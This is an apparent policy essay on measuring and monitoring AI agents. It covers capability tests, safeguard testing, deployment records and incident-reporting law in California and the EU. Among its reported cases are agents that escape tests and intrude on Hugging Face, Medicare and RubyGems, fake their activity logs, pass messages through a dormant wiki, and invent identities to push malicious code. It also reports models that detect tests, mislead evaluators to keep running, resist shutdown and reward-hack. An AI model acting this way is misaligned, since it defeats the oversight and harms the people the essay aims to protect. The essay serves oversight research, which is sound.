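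Success rates also depend on how success is defined. OpenAI's rates count tasks that an agent finished without human intervention. But in September, Fortune (2026) reported from an earlier OpenAI post that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. That post, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could fit that description and still need help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completes, which would count as failures if success required finishing without intervention.

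### Better tools and falling costs

A time horizon measures a model together with the software around it. Before the main test, METR tries several versions of this software on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable one and fixes any faults. A company that later builds better tools may get more from the same model, so a published horizon is more likely to understate than overstate what the model can do. Kwa and colleagues say the main reasons horizons have grown include improvements in reliability, reasoning, recovery from mistakes and skill with tools.

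Test results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to use. If a run stops because the model has reached that limit, the failure may reflect the limit and not the model's ability. METR checks for this, but a monitor that compared two laboratories' results without knowing their limits could wrongly conclude that the model with the higher limit was more capable.

Horizons also don't measure cost. The cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). At that rate, a task that costs $130 today would cost $10 in a year and less than $1 in two. Some abilities have become cheaper much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a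 cent.

Testing the best model on its release date shows a monitor what a well-funded user can do, but not when the same ability becomes cheap enough for almost anyone. A dangerous ability that costs $10,000 a run calls for different precautions from one that costs $10, even if the models have the same time horizon. The monitor would have to keep testing cheaper models against old results, which is tedious and easy to drop when a more capable model appears.

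### Tests wear out

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish between models, and even a much stronger successor could gain at most 2.4 percentage points.

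The test was useful for 14 months. A monitor that relied on it alone would have seen very fast progress followed by almost none, although models could have kept improving at the same rate.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It had to draw on other evidence, including a small amount from Anthropic, to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

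Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. Timing three people on each of 20 week-long tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. This is probably why so many of the long tasks have estimated rather than measured times. Tests can also lose their value if the problems get into a model's training data. METR keeps some tasks private, and when it tests openly available models, it uses only hosting companies that agree not to retain its data.

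An international monitor would therefore need a budget for replacing tests. It should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, to distinguish a jump in ability from the effect of changing the test. METR did something like this in January, and its upper estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

### Models that companies have not released

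METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and not for all of them. Its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Testing one model takes at least one to two weeks. Public figures therefore lag behind the models companies use internally, and would not have covered the unreleased models behind the Hugging Face incident. The UN report also finds that leading developers have begun restricting models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, so the most capable systems may never appear on a public chart.

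Outside testers get some access before release, on the developer's terms. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on one task, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

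METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Rundown AI reported. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

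The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and whether METR's findings depended on that material. An international monitor would need at least that right, because developers have a reasonable commercial case for some secrecy and an obvious temptation to keep more secret than that case justifies. Access is also harder for governments that host no leading developer. The UN report finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models even with access.

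### Whether agents stay within their limits

Testing safeguards means setting an agent a limit and counting how often the agent breaks it. The count is meaningful only alongside the number of opportunities the agent had, since ten breaches in 20 runs is a far higher rate than ten in 20,000. A monitor would also need separate rates for minor breaches, such as one that costs a firm $5, and serious ones, such as one that exposes customers' bank details.

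A perfect test result does not rule out failures in use. If a purchasing agent completes 300 test orders without exceeding its authority, the true rate of breaches could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence (by a standard statistical rule, the upper limit is three divided by the number of clean runs). If 5,000 firms each used the agent for two orders a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 unauthorised orders a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs, and would have to repeat them after any change that might affect the agent's behaviour.

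The choice of tasks matters here as much as it does for measuring ability. An agent with an easy job has little reason to go outside its limits. In the OpenAI incident, the agents' messages were overwhelmingly about tasks that the models had never solved. Tests should therefore include tasks that an agent cannot finish within its permissions, where the right response is to stop and report the problem, even though an ordinary test of ability would score that as a failure.

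METR's check for reward hacking already produces some of this evidence. Its reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring, and correct the results before estimating a horizon. A monitor could publish the rate of reward hacking separately. If the horizon and that rate both doubled, the rise in reward hacking might matter more.

### Whether operators can stop them

The stop button that the EU requires in high-risk systems is useful only if it works on a running agent. A test can measure what share of agents stop, how long they keep acting after the command, and what state they leave behind. Small failure rates matter when there are many agents. The OpenAI incident involved about 1,200, and a stop command that worked 99% of the time would have left about 12 running.

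The UN report notes that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This is good evidence that such behaviour is possible, but not of how common it is, because researchers often design these experiments to provoke it. A way of stopping an agent that depends on its cooperation is therefore weaker than one that cuts off its access to tools from outside. Testers should record which kind they tried. They should also test again after every repair, since OpenAI's July fix failed the same day.

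### Whether test behaviour predicts behaviour in use

Leading AI systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and at producing misleading results that would favour their continued operation, according to the UN report. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind would add more good results, making the estimate of its behaviour look more precise when it is still wrong.

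The most direct check is to compare how often the same kind of breach occurs in tests and in real use. If an agent exceeds its authority once in 1,000 test tasks but once in 100 real ones, the tests understate the problem tenfold, and a monitor could trust the next version's test results correspondingly less. This check requires good records of what agents do in real use, and it misses any breach those records omit. It is also slow for rare events, because a serious breach that happens once in a million tasks will first show up when a firm is already using the agent.

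Test results can also overstate how badly a product would behave. OpenAI's models had reduced safeguards in the hacking tests, so they probably behaved worse than its public products would. Regulators need clearly labelled results from tests with safeguards removed, which measure the model itself, and from tests with safeguards in place, which measure the product.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

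In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

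This is useful evidence that safeguard tests can change a costly decision. A test of ability alone could not have done so, because it would not have shown that a more capable model was also less obedient. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, two months after an incident that gave it strong reasons to be careful. The case is weak evidence of what a company would do under heavier commercial pressure or without a recent, embarrassing incident. An outside body that wanted the same result every time would need thresholds agreed in advance.

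OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company may have corrected the underlying behaviour or just adjusted the model until it passed the particular tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. Tests that the developer hasn't seen would help distinguish these possibilities, so a monitor has good reason to keep some of its own tests undisclosed. The monitor would also need to know whether staff can still use a shelved model, since deciding not to release a model doesn't by itself restrict internal use.

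### The minimum record for each test

Published results often lack the details needed to compare them. For OpenAI's o3 model, tdo quotes a METR time horizon of 92 minutes, while Kwa and colleagues give about 110. If reports don't state which versions of the tasks and analysis produced each number, a reader might mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

The table shows a minimum record for the two invented purchasing and software agents from the examples above. The costs and the error range for the horizon are also invented.

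| Field | Test of ability | Test of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and date, and whether the public can use it | The same, plus any safeguards removed for the test |
| Tools | Software around the model, and what it could access | The same, plus permissions and stop controls |
| Effort spent | 50 tasks, six runs each, with limits on time and text | 300 orders, including some the agent could not complete within its limits |
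| Cost | $4 a run | $1 a run |
| Result | Horizon of 2 hours at 50% and 30 minutes at 80% | No breaches |
| Uncertainty | 1 to 4 hours for the 50% horizon | Up to 1% of orders, if real orders resemble the test |

Each record also needs the version of the test, the date, who ran it and any human help. When a developer refuses to disclose a field, such as the tools it uses internally, the monitor should mark the field as withheld and name the developer, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for a test that never took place.

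## Recording where agents work and what they are permitted to do

A test record describes one agent under known conditions, but not how many firms use it or what they have connected it to. Anthropic's vending-machine agent, for example, lost money partly because it could set its own prices. It gave discounts to employees who asked and repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

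The number of users matters too. Suppose 5,000 firms each let a purchasing agent place two orders a day without approval, at an average of $150 per order. The agents would spend $1.5 million a day that nobody has checked, while a much stronger research agent with read-only access would spend nothing. Ranking the two by time horizon would put them in the wrong order, at least for financial losses.

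### What to count

Six quantities cover most of this exposure. The last column applies them to the candle firm's purchase of 500 boxes.

| Quantity | What to record | The candle firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running | Separate deployments, and the most copies running at once | One deployment, one copy |
| Sector | The firm's business and the kind of task | Retail, purchasing |
| Permissions | Tools the agent can use, whether to read or to act, and any limits | Reads stock and catalogues, and spends up to $200 alone |
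| Unsupervised work | Time and number of actions between one human input and the next | Three tool calls, then a pause for approval |
| Human approval | Share of actions a person approves, for each kind of action | One of five tool calls, but every order above $200 |
| Reversibility | Whether the firm can undo the action, and for how long | Yes, until the supplier ships the boxes |

Each quantity needs a careful definition. The OpenAI incident involved one company but about 1,200 agents, and a monitor would want both numbers. Adoption figures also depend on what is counted. In a 2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the use of agents as still early. Both can be right, because many experiments never become working deployments.

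The approval rate is especially easy to misread. The candle firm's owner approves only 20% of the agent's tool calls, which sounds lax, but those include all of its large orders. If the agent searched ten more catalogues, the overall rate would fall to 7% with no change in oversight. A monitor should therefore publish separate rates for payments, deletions, outgoing messages and other consequential actions.

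### Public surveys of products

The AI Agent Index is a public database of what developers disclose about their agents. Casper, Bailey and colleagues published the first edition in *The AI Agent Index* (2025). The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The information comes from public documents and developers' corrections, not from tests of the agents.

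| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| No documented default for telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |

Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. Developers of business agents left more of their entries empty (66%) than developers of chat agents (44%). This matters because business agents often run with little supervision. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1, where the user directs each step, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat agents are mostly at levels 1 to 3. Businesses set up their agents with close human involvement, but the finished agents often run at levels 3 to 5, starting work when an email arrives or a database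 changes.

The Index is useful for showing which controls a product offers, but not which ones customers use. If the candle firm had built its agent with one of these products, the Index might show that the product supports approvals, but not that the owner had set the limit at $200. It also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. Only four developers sent substantive comments. An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, so the developer may have a safeguard it hasn't described.

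The two editions also can't show a trend, because the second used different criteria and questions and covered fewer agents in more depth. A monitor would have to keep some questions the same every year, even if it later found better ones.

### Tools that agents can download

Much of an agent's power comes from its tools, and many of those are public. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, analyse it or act, for example by editing a file or sending money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Most supported tasks with moderate consequences, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly.

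"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could obtain for about a quarter of the tools. A firm may download a payment tool and never run it, or download it once and make 10,000 payments. Private tools don't appear in the data. The method is therefore better at detecting changes in what agents could do than at measuring what they did.

Tracking published tools may give early warning, though. A programmer published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one in its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. This is only one example, but the UK's financial authorities have taken part in a trial that used the method to track agents' payment tools. Anyone repeating the tracking would need software to sort the tools, because their supply is no longer limited by how fast people can program. By February 2026, 62% of new tool packages showed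 signs that AI had helped to write them.

### Usage data from developers

Developers can see much more, because their models process each request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sources. Data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, covers whole sessions but only one product. Data from other companies' software that uses Claude covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls and could not reliably link them into complete tasks.

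In Claude Code, the typical stretch of work between human inputs lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic argues that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, and contrasts these times with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But METR's estimate refers to how long a person would need for a task, while Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes. The gap is therefore weak support for Anthropic's argument, and Anthropic accepts that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

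Its findings on approval are more useful. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Recording only approvals would therefore overstate the decline in oversight, because some of it had shifted from approving actions to interrupting them. Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Singapore's concern about people approving actions without checking them also supports it.

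Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from other companies' software. Of these, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher. If an agent edits a file 200 times and then sends one irrevocable payment in each task, about 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but every task includes an irreversible action.

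These figures describe one developer's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering. The figures are already old. In a later study of Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Company reports to the OECD

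The G7 asked the OECD to create a way for companies to report how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI. Reporting is voluntary and the reports are public. The OECD launched a second version in May 2026, with questions about agents and a simpler form for small firms. More than 50 organisations, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). By the end of September, 31 had reported (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, *Inside AI risk management*, 2026). The next full analysis will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

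The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, reported the first findings on agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those have specific ways to identify the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the model, tools, data and connections. Firm size doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since one of the eight has fewer than ten employees. That firm checks what each AI tool "could do without human action".

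The questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework v2.0* limit what can be learned from the answers. In the main question on agents, organisations select which kinds of control they apply: limits on actions, human oversight, monitoring or logging. A company that requires approval for every payment ticks the same box as one that requires it only before deleting a database. The question doesn't cover how many agents the company runs or what share of their actions people approve. It applies to any system that can plan, act or use tools, but the accompanying note repeats the OECD's narrower definition of agentic AI, so two firms with identical purchasing agents could answer differently.

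A ticked box also does not prove that the control works. Brookings, a US think tank, has recommended stronger verification of the reports. Adding a few numerical questions would be an easy first step, and the form already includes a question on whether organisations publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI.

In September, the OECD published interviews with 25 of the 74 organisations it had contacted. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none reported giving agents unlimited autonomy, and they commonly required human approval for irreversible actions such as payments. However, organisations with poor controls had the least reason to agree to an interview.

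### Identifiers, logs and registries

Surveys and voluntary reports depend on what companies choose to describe. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed collecting evidence from the agents' activity. They assessed real-time monitoring, activity logs, and agent identifiers, which show which system acted and who is responsible for it. Developers have since built parts of all three.

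OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent has the most advanced identifier in the 2025 Index. It attaches a digital signature to every request it sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against a key OpenAI has published. A valid signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't show which customer gave the instruction or whether they had the authority to give it, so the identifier is incomplete.

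No other agent in the Index signs its requests. Seven of the 30 give websites a stable name and a list of internet addresses to check. Another six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Websites can easily block an agent that identifies itself, so developers have a motive to disguise theirs. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Identifiers will probably spread slowly unless websites give identified agents better access than anonymous ones.

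Real-time monitoring is also patchy. Staufer and colleagues found that five agents have a mode that lets users watch critical actions as they happen, and ten provide detailed records of their actions and reasoning. These logs provide evidence after an incident and data for statistics. However, the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, warns that understanding why an agent acted may require an intensive investigation of its logs. For statistics, simple facts such as "payment, $260, approved" are more useful than the agent's explanation.

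Registries are the least developed of these sources. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists an "agent inventory" among the foundations of a secure system. A public registry would extend the idea from one organisation to a country. Each entry would cover one deployment and name the responsible firm, its sector, and the agent's model, tools and limits. The registry could give the best count of agents and permissions, but only if entries updated automatically whenever a firm changed what its agent could do.

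### From one order to a national figure

The box order shows what a country would have to remove from a log before using it for statistics. This procedure is only a proposal, and its figures are invented.

1. **The log entry.** The ordering tool records the time, the agent's identifier, the supplier, 500 boxes, $260, the delivery address, and the name of the owner who approved the order. The log also contains the owner's original instruction.
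2. **Categories.** Software at the firm reduces this to "small retailer, purchase, $200 to $500, approved by a person, reversible until shipping". It drops the owner's name, address and instruction because they are personal data, and the supplier, exact price and quantity because they could be trade secrets. It does both before anything leaves the firm.
3. **The firm's total.** The software adds up the month's orders and sends two numbers to the national statistics office: 22 orders, of which a person approved five. The office keeps them confidential, since a one-person firm's totals may still be personal data.
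4. **The national figure.** The office combines the returns of 2,000 small retailers, whose agents placed 44,000 orders. People approved 11,000 of them, so the office publishes a rate of 25%. It withholds any figure that covers only a few firms or that one large firm dominates, because a competitor could work out that firm's numbers.
5. **The international comparison.** An international body receives the published table and the definitions behind it, but no logs.

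The office also has to avoid counting an order more than once, because the same order may appear in the records of the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the candle firm and the supplier. Counting orders only at the ordering tool, where the action takes place, would prevent double counting.

Anthropic withholds figures for any group of actions that involves too few customers or tool calls. This protects customers but hides rare uses, and a dangerous new use is likely to be rare at first. A regulator would need to receive even very small counts, in confidence, for a short list of high-risk permissions such as control of industrial equipment.

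### Surveillance and cost

An agent's log can contain somebody's emails, medical questions and bank details, so a government that collected raw logs would have a powerful surveillance tool. Collecting only totals would avoid most of this risk. Some measures don't need users' data. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, and a monitor could similarly read an agent's permissions from its settings.

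But strong privacy makes the figures harder to check. Anthropic's researchers couldn't manually inspect the data behind their estimates, so they relied on Claude's classifications and validated them against internal data where they could. An outside monitor could ask a sample of volunteers to let it compare their logs with the totals. Employees also need protection, since records of how often and how quickly they approve an agent's actions reveal how they work.

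A more practical objection is that reporting takes time. If each of 5,000 small firms spent an hour a month on it, the total would be 60,000 hours a year. A random sample of 500 firms would spend 6,000 hours, and would still be large enough to estimate, to within about four percentage points, the share of firms that require approval for payments. The Hiroshima form includes an optional question for organisations to estimate their compliance costs.

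Software suppliers could do much of the recording. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could report on a large part of the market, because nearly all the agents in the Index rely on their GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They would miss any human review in a customer's own software, so a small survey of deployers would still be necessary. Relying on these three companies would also give them a great deal of control over the official account of their own industry, so the monitor would need the right to audit them.

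### Agents outside the records

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to run on their own computers. When a firm or a criminal builds an agent on one, the model's developer doesn't see the requests, and the agent's owner might not register it or report anything. Neither Anthropic's data nor the Hiroshima reports indicate even roughly how many such agents exist.

Most agents still need other people's services to do much. An agent needs a bank or payment company to buy something, and a mail provider to send emails. Chan and colleagues considered companies that supply hardware and software services as possible sources of information about decentralised use. Stein's method counts tools, so it also works whichever model an agent uses.

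Comparing the registry with other sources could show roughly how much it misses. If payment companies recognised 1,000 purchases by agents and the registry could account for 800, about a fifth of these purchases would have come from unregistered agents. But the payment companies would miss any agent that passed as a person, and six commercial products in the Index already imitate ordinary browsers. The comparison would therefore work reasonably well for finding careless firms, but poorly for finding criminals. It would also miss any agent that works only on files on its owner's computer, although such an agent could do less harm to others.

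### Why firms may prefer not to know

Even honest firms have a reason to keep poor records. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that better monitoring gives regulators more evidence against the firm that does it. Detailed logs also oblige a firm to act on what it finds, when with few records it could plausibly claim ignorance. The incentive is strongest, and firms "will naturally prefer ignorance", they write, when the information arrives too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish who was responsible.

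One response is to stop organisations from using ignorance as a defence. Under EU data-protection law, an organisation must be able to show that it complies, so missing records count against it. When the Dutch tax authority's automated system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The country's data-protection regulator rejected that defence. But Reed and colleagues also find that strict duties soften in practice, because regulators issue guidance and find it hard to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures. A firm that kept the minimum records and followed the guidance might still fare better than one that investigated further and found more problems.

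Regulators can also reward openness. The ICO says in its enforcement policy that it will take self-reporting into account, but this helps only if firms believe a reduced penalty is worth more than the chance of never getting caught. A compulsory minimum record is more dependable, because a missing log is then itself a breach, which an inspector can find without proving any harm. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and keep logs, but most purchasing agents would fall outside this requirement.

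A statistics office could promise never to pass a firm's return to regulators, as many offices already do with business surveys. Firms would then have much less reason to hide bad results. But an official who noticed a dangerous agent in a firm's return could not warn anyone with the power to stop it.

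## Reporting incidents and near misses

Incident reports are meant to provide the warnings that confidential statistics can't. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set on it, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. If a fraudster tricks the candle firm's agent into paying for boxes that never arrive, that is an incident, but if the bank blocks the payment, the same mistake by the agent is a near miss.

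Authorities define "incident" and "near miss" differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, counts near misses as a kind of incident and found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Reporting duties have since taken effect in California and the EU, but the two sets of rules cover different events.

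### Where information gets lost

A report is useful only if somebody detects the event, identifies the agent responsible, classifies the event correctly and tells an authority. Somebody then has to investigate, correct the fault and share the lesson. In 2026, information went missing at each of these steps.

In late July Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the open internet and entered outside organisations' systems, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April. A spot check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. In another case, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found this activity before OpenAI's monitoring or any regulator did,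 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Victims may be unable to attribute an incident to a particular agent, and agent identifiers help only when the agent uses one. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by its intruder and knew from how they were carried out that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it could not publicly say whose agent until OpenAI came forward. A smaller victim might not even realise that an agent was involved. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, but someone who believed those accounts belonged to people would have reported ordinary fraud, if they reported anything.

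OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and the German wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developer did not intend (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The label matters because companies have established procedures and deadlines for security breaches, but OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment (Euronews, 2026).

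In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Informal contact may give officials the same facts, but it doesn't oblige the company to explain the cause or send updates.

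OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident, but only events in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account for May and most of June.

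**Correction.** OpenAI's July repair failed the same day, so a report that listed it as the remedy would have quickly been out of date. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), notes that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is using another one. This claim does not show that the replacement behaves better.

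Anthropic traced its three incidents to a test environment with live internet access, although according to the instructions, Claude had none. Because Anthropic published the cause, other developers can check their own environments for the same fault. IST found that recent disclosures varied in detail, with the UK AI Security Institute providing the most complete.

### Duties in California and the EU

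California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and the voluntary code of practice adds deadlines and a list of what reports should contain. Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises these additions, and the law firm BCLP reports the shortest deadlines.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
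| What triggers a report | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model, or from loss of control; harm on a catastrophic scale; some deception of the developer | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity and 15 for other serious harm |
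| Who receives it | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in a 24-hour case | The AI Office |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU report is also much more detailed. Under the code, it includes a timeline, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's form requires the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official could count incidents from this information alone but would learn little about how to prevent them.

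OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack, but in California, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt, and California counts harm as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The remaining ground for reporting is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. METR's investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. One can therefore reasonably argue that the incident qualified, depending on what "materially" means. Snow commented roughly two weeks before METR published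 its findings. His office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Such a high threshold fits poorly with the purpose of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. An office that hears only about deaths and near-catastrophes will have little evidence until it is too late to use it. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it, limiting some categories of incident to events that caused actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law requires the state to review annually which developers are covered, but not what counts as an incident.

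A lack of reports is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing reportable happened, that companies missed incidents, or that they chose not to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

New York and Illinois have also passed reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that no US transparency law passed so far would cover events like these. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack (Constantin, 2026).

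Neither California's duty nor the EU's duty on model providers would apply to the candle firm. If its agent overspent, the firm could complain to its supplier, but these rules would not require it to tell a regulator.

### Whether the EU rules cover tests

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) says the Hugging Face case was reportable in the EU, but future cases may not be. Much of the uncertainty is about testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

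The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

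The disagreement is partly about whether the exemption covers only the test or also whatever the agent does after it escapes. An escaped agent is acting in the real world, but a court could hold that "testing in real-world conditions" means a test deliberately run there. Reading the phrase to include escapes makes more sense as policy, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was for sale. But judges have to apply the text, and companies have good lawyers to argue for the narrower reading.

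The Hugging Face case may not settle what happens when every model involved in an incident is unreleased. The two companies attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model. If OpenAI already offered GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the Commission could rely on OpenAI's duties for that model and leave the question open.

The AI Office has begun to test its powers. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month.

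### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's published cases

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

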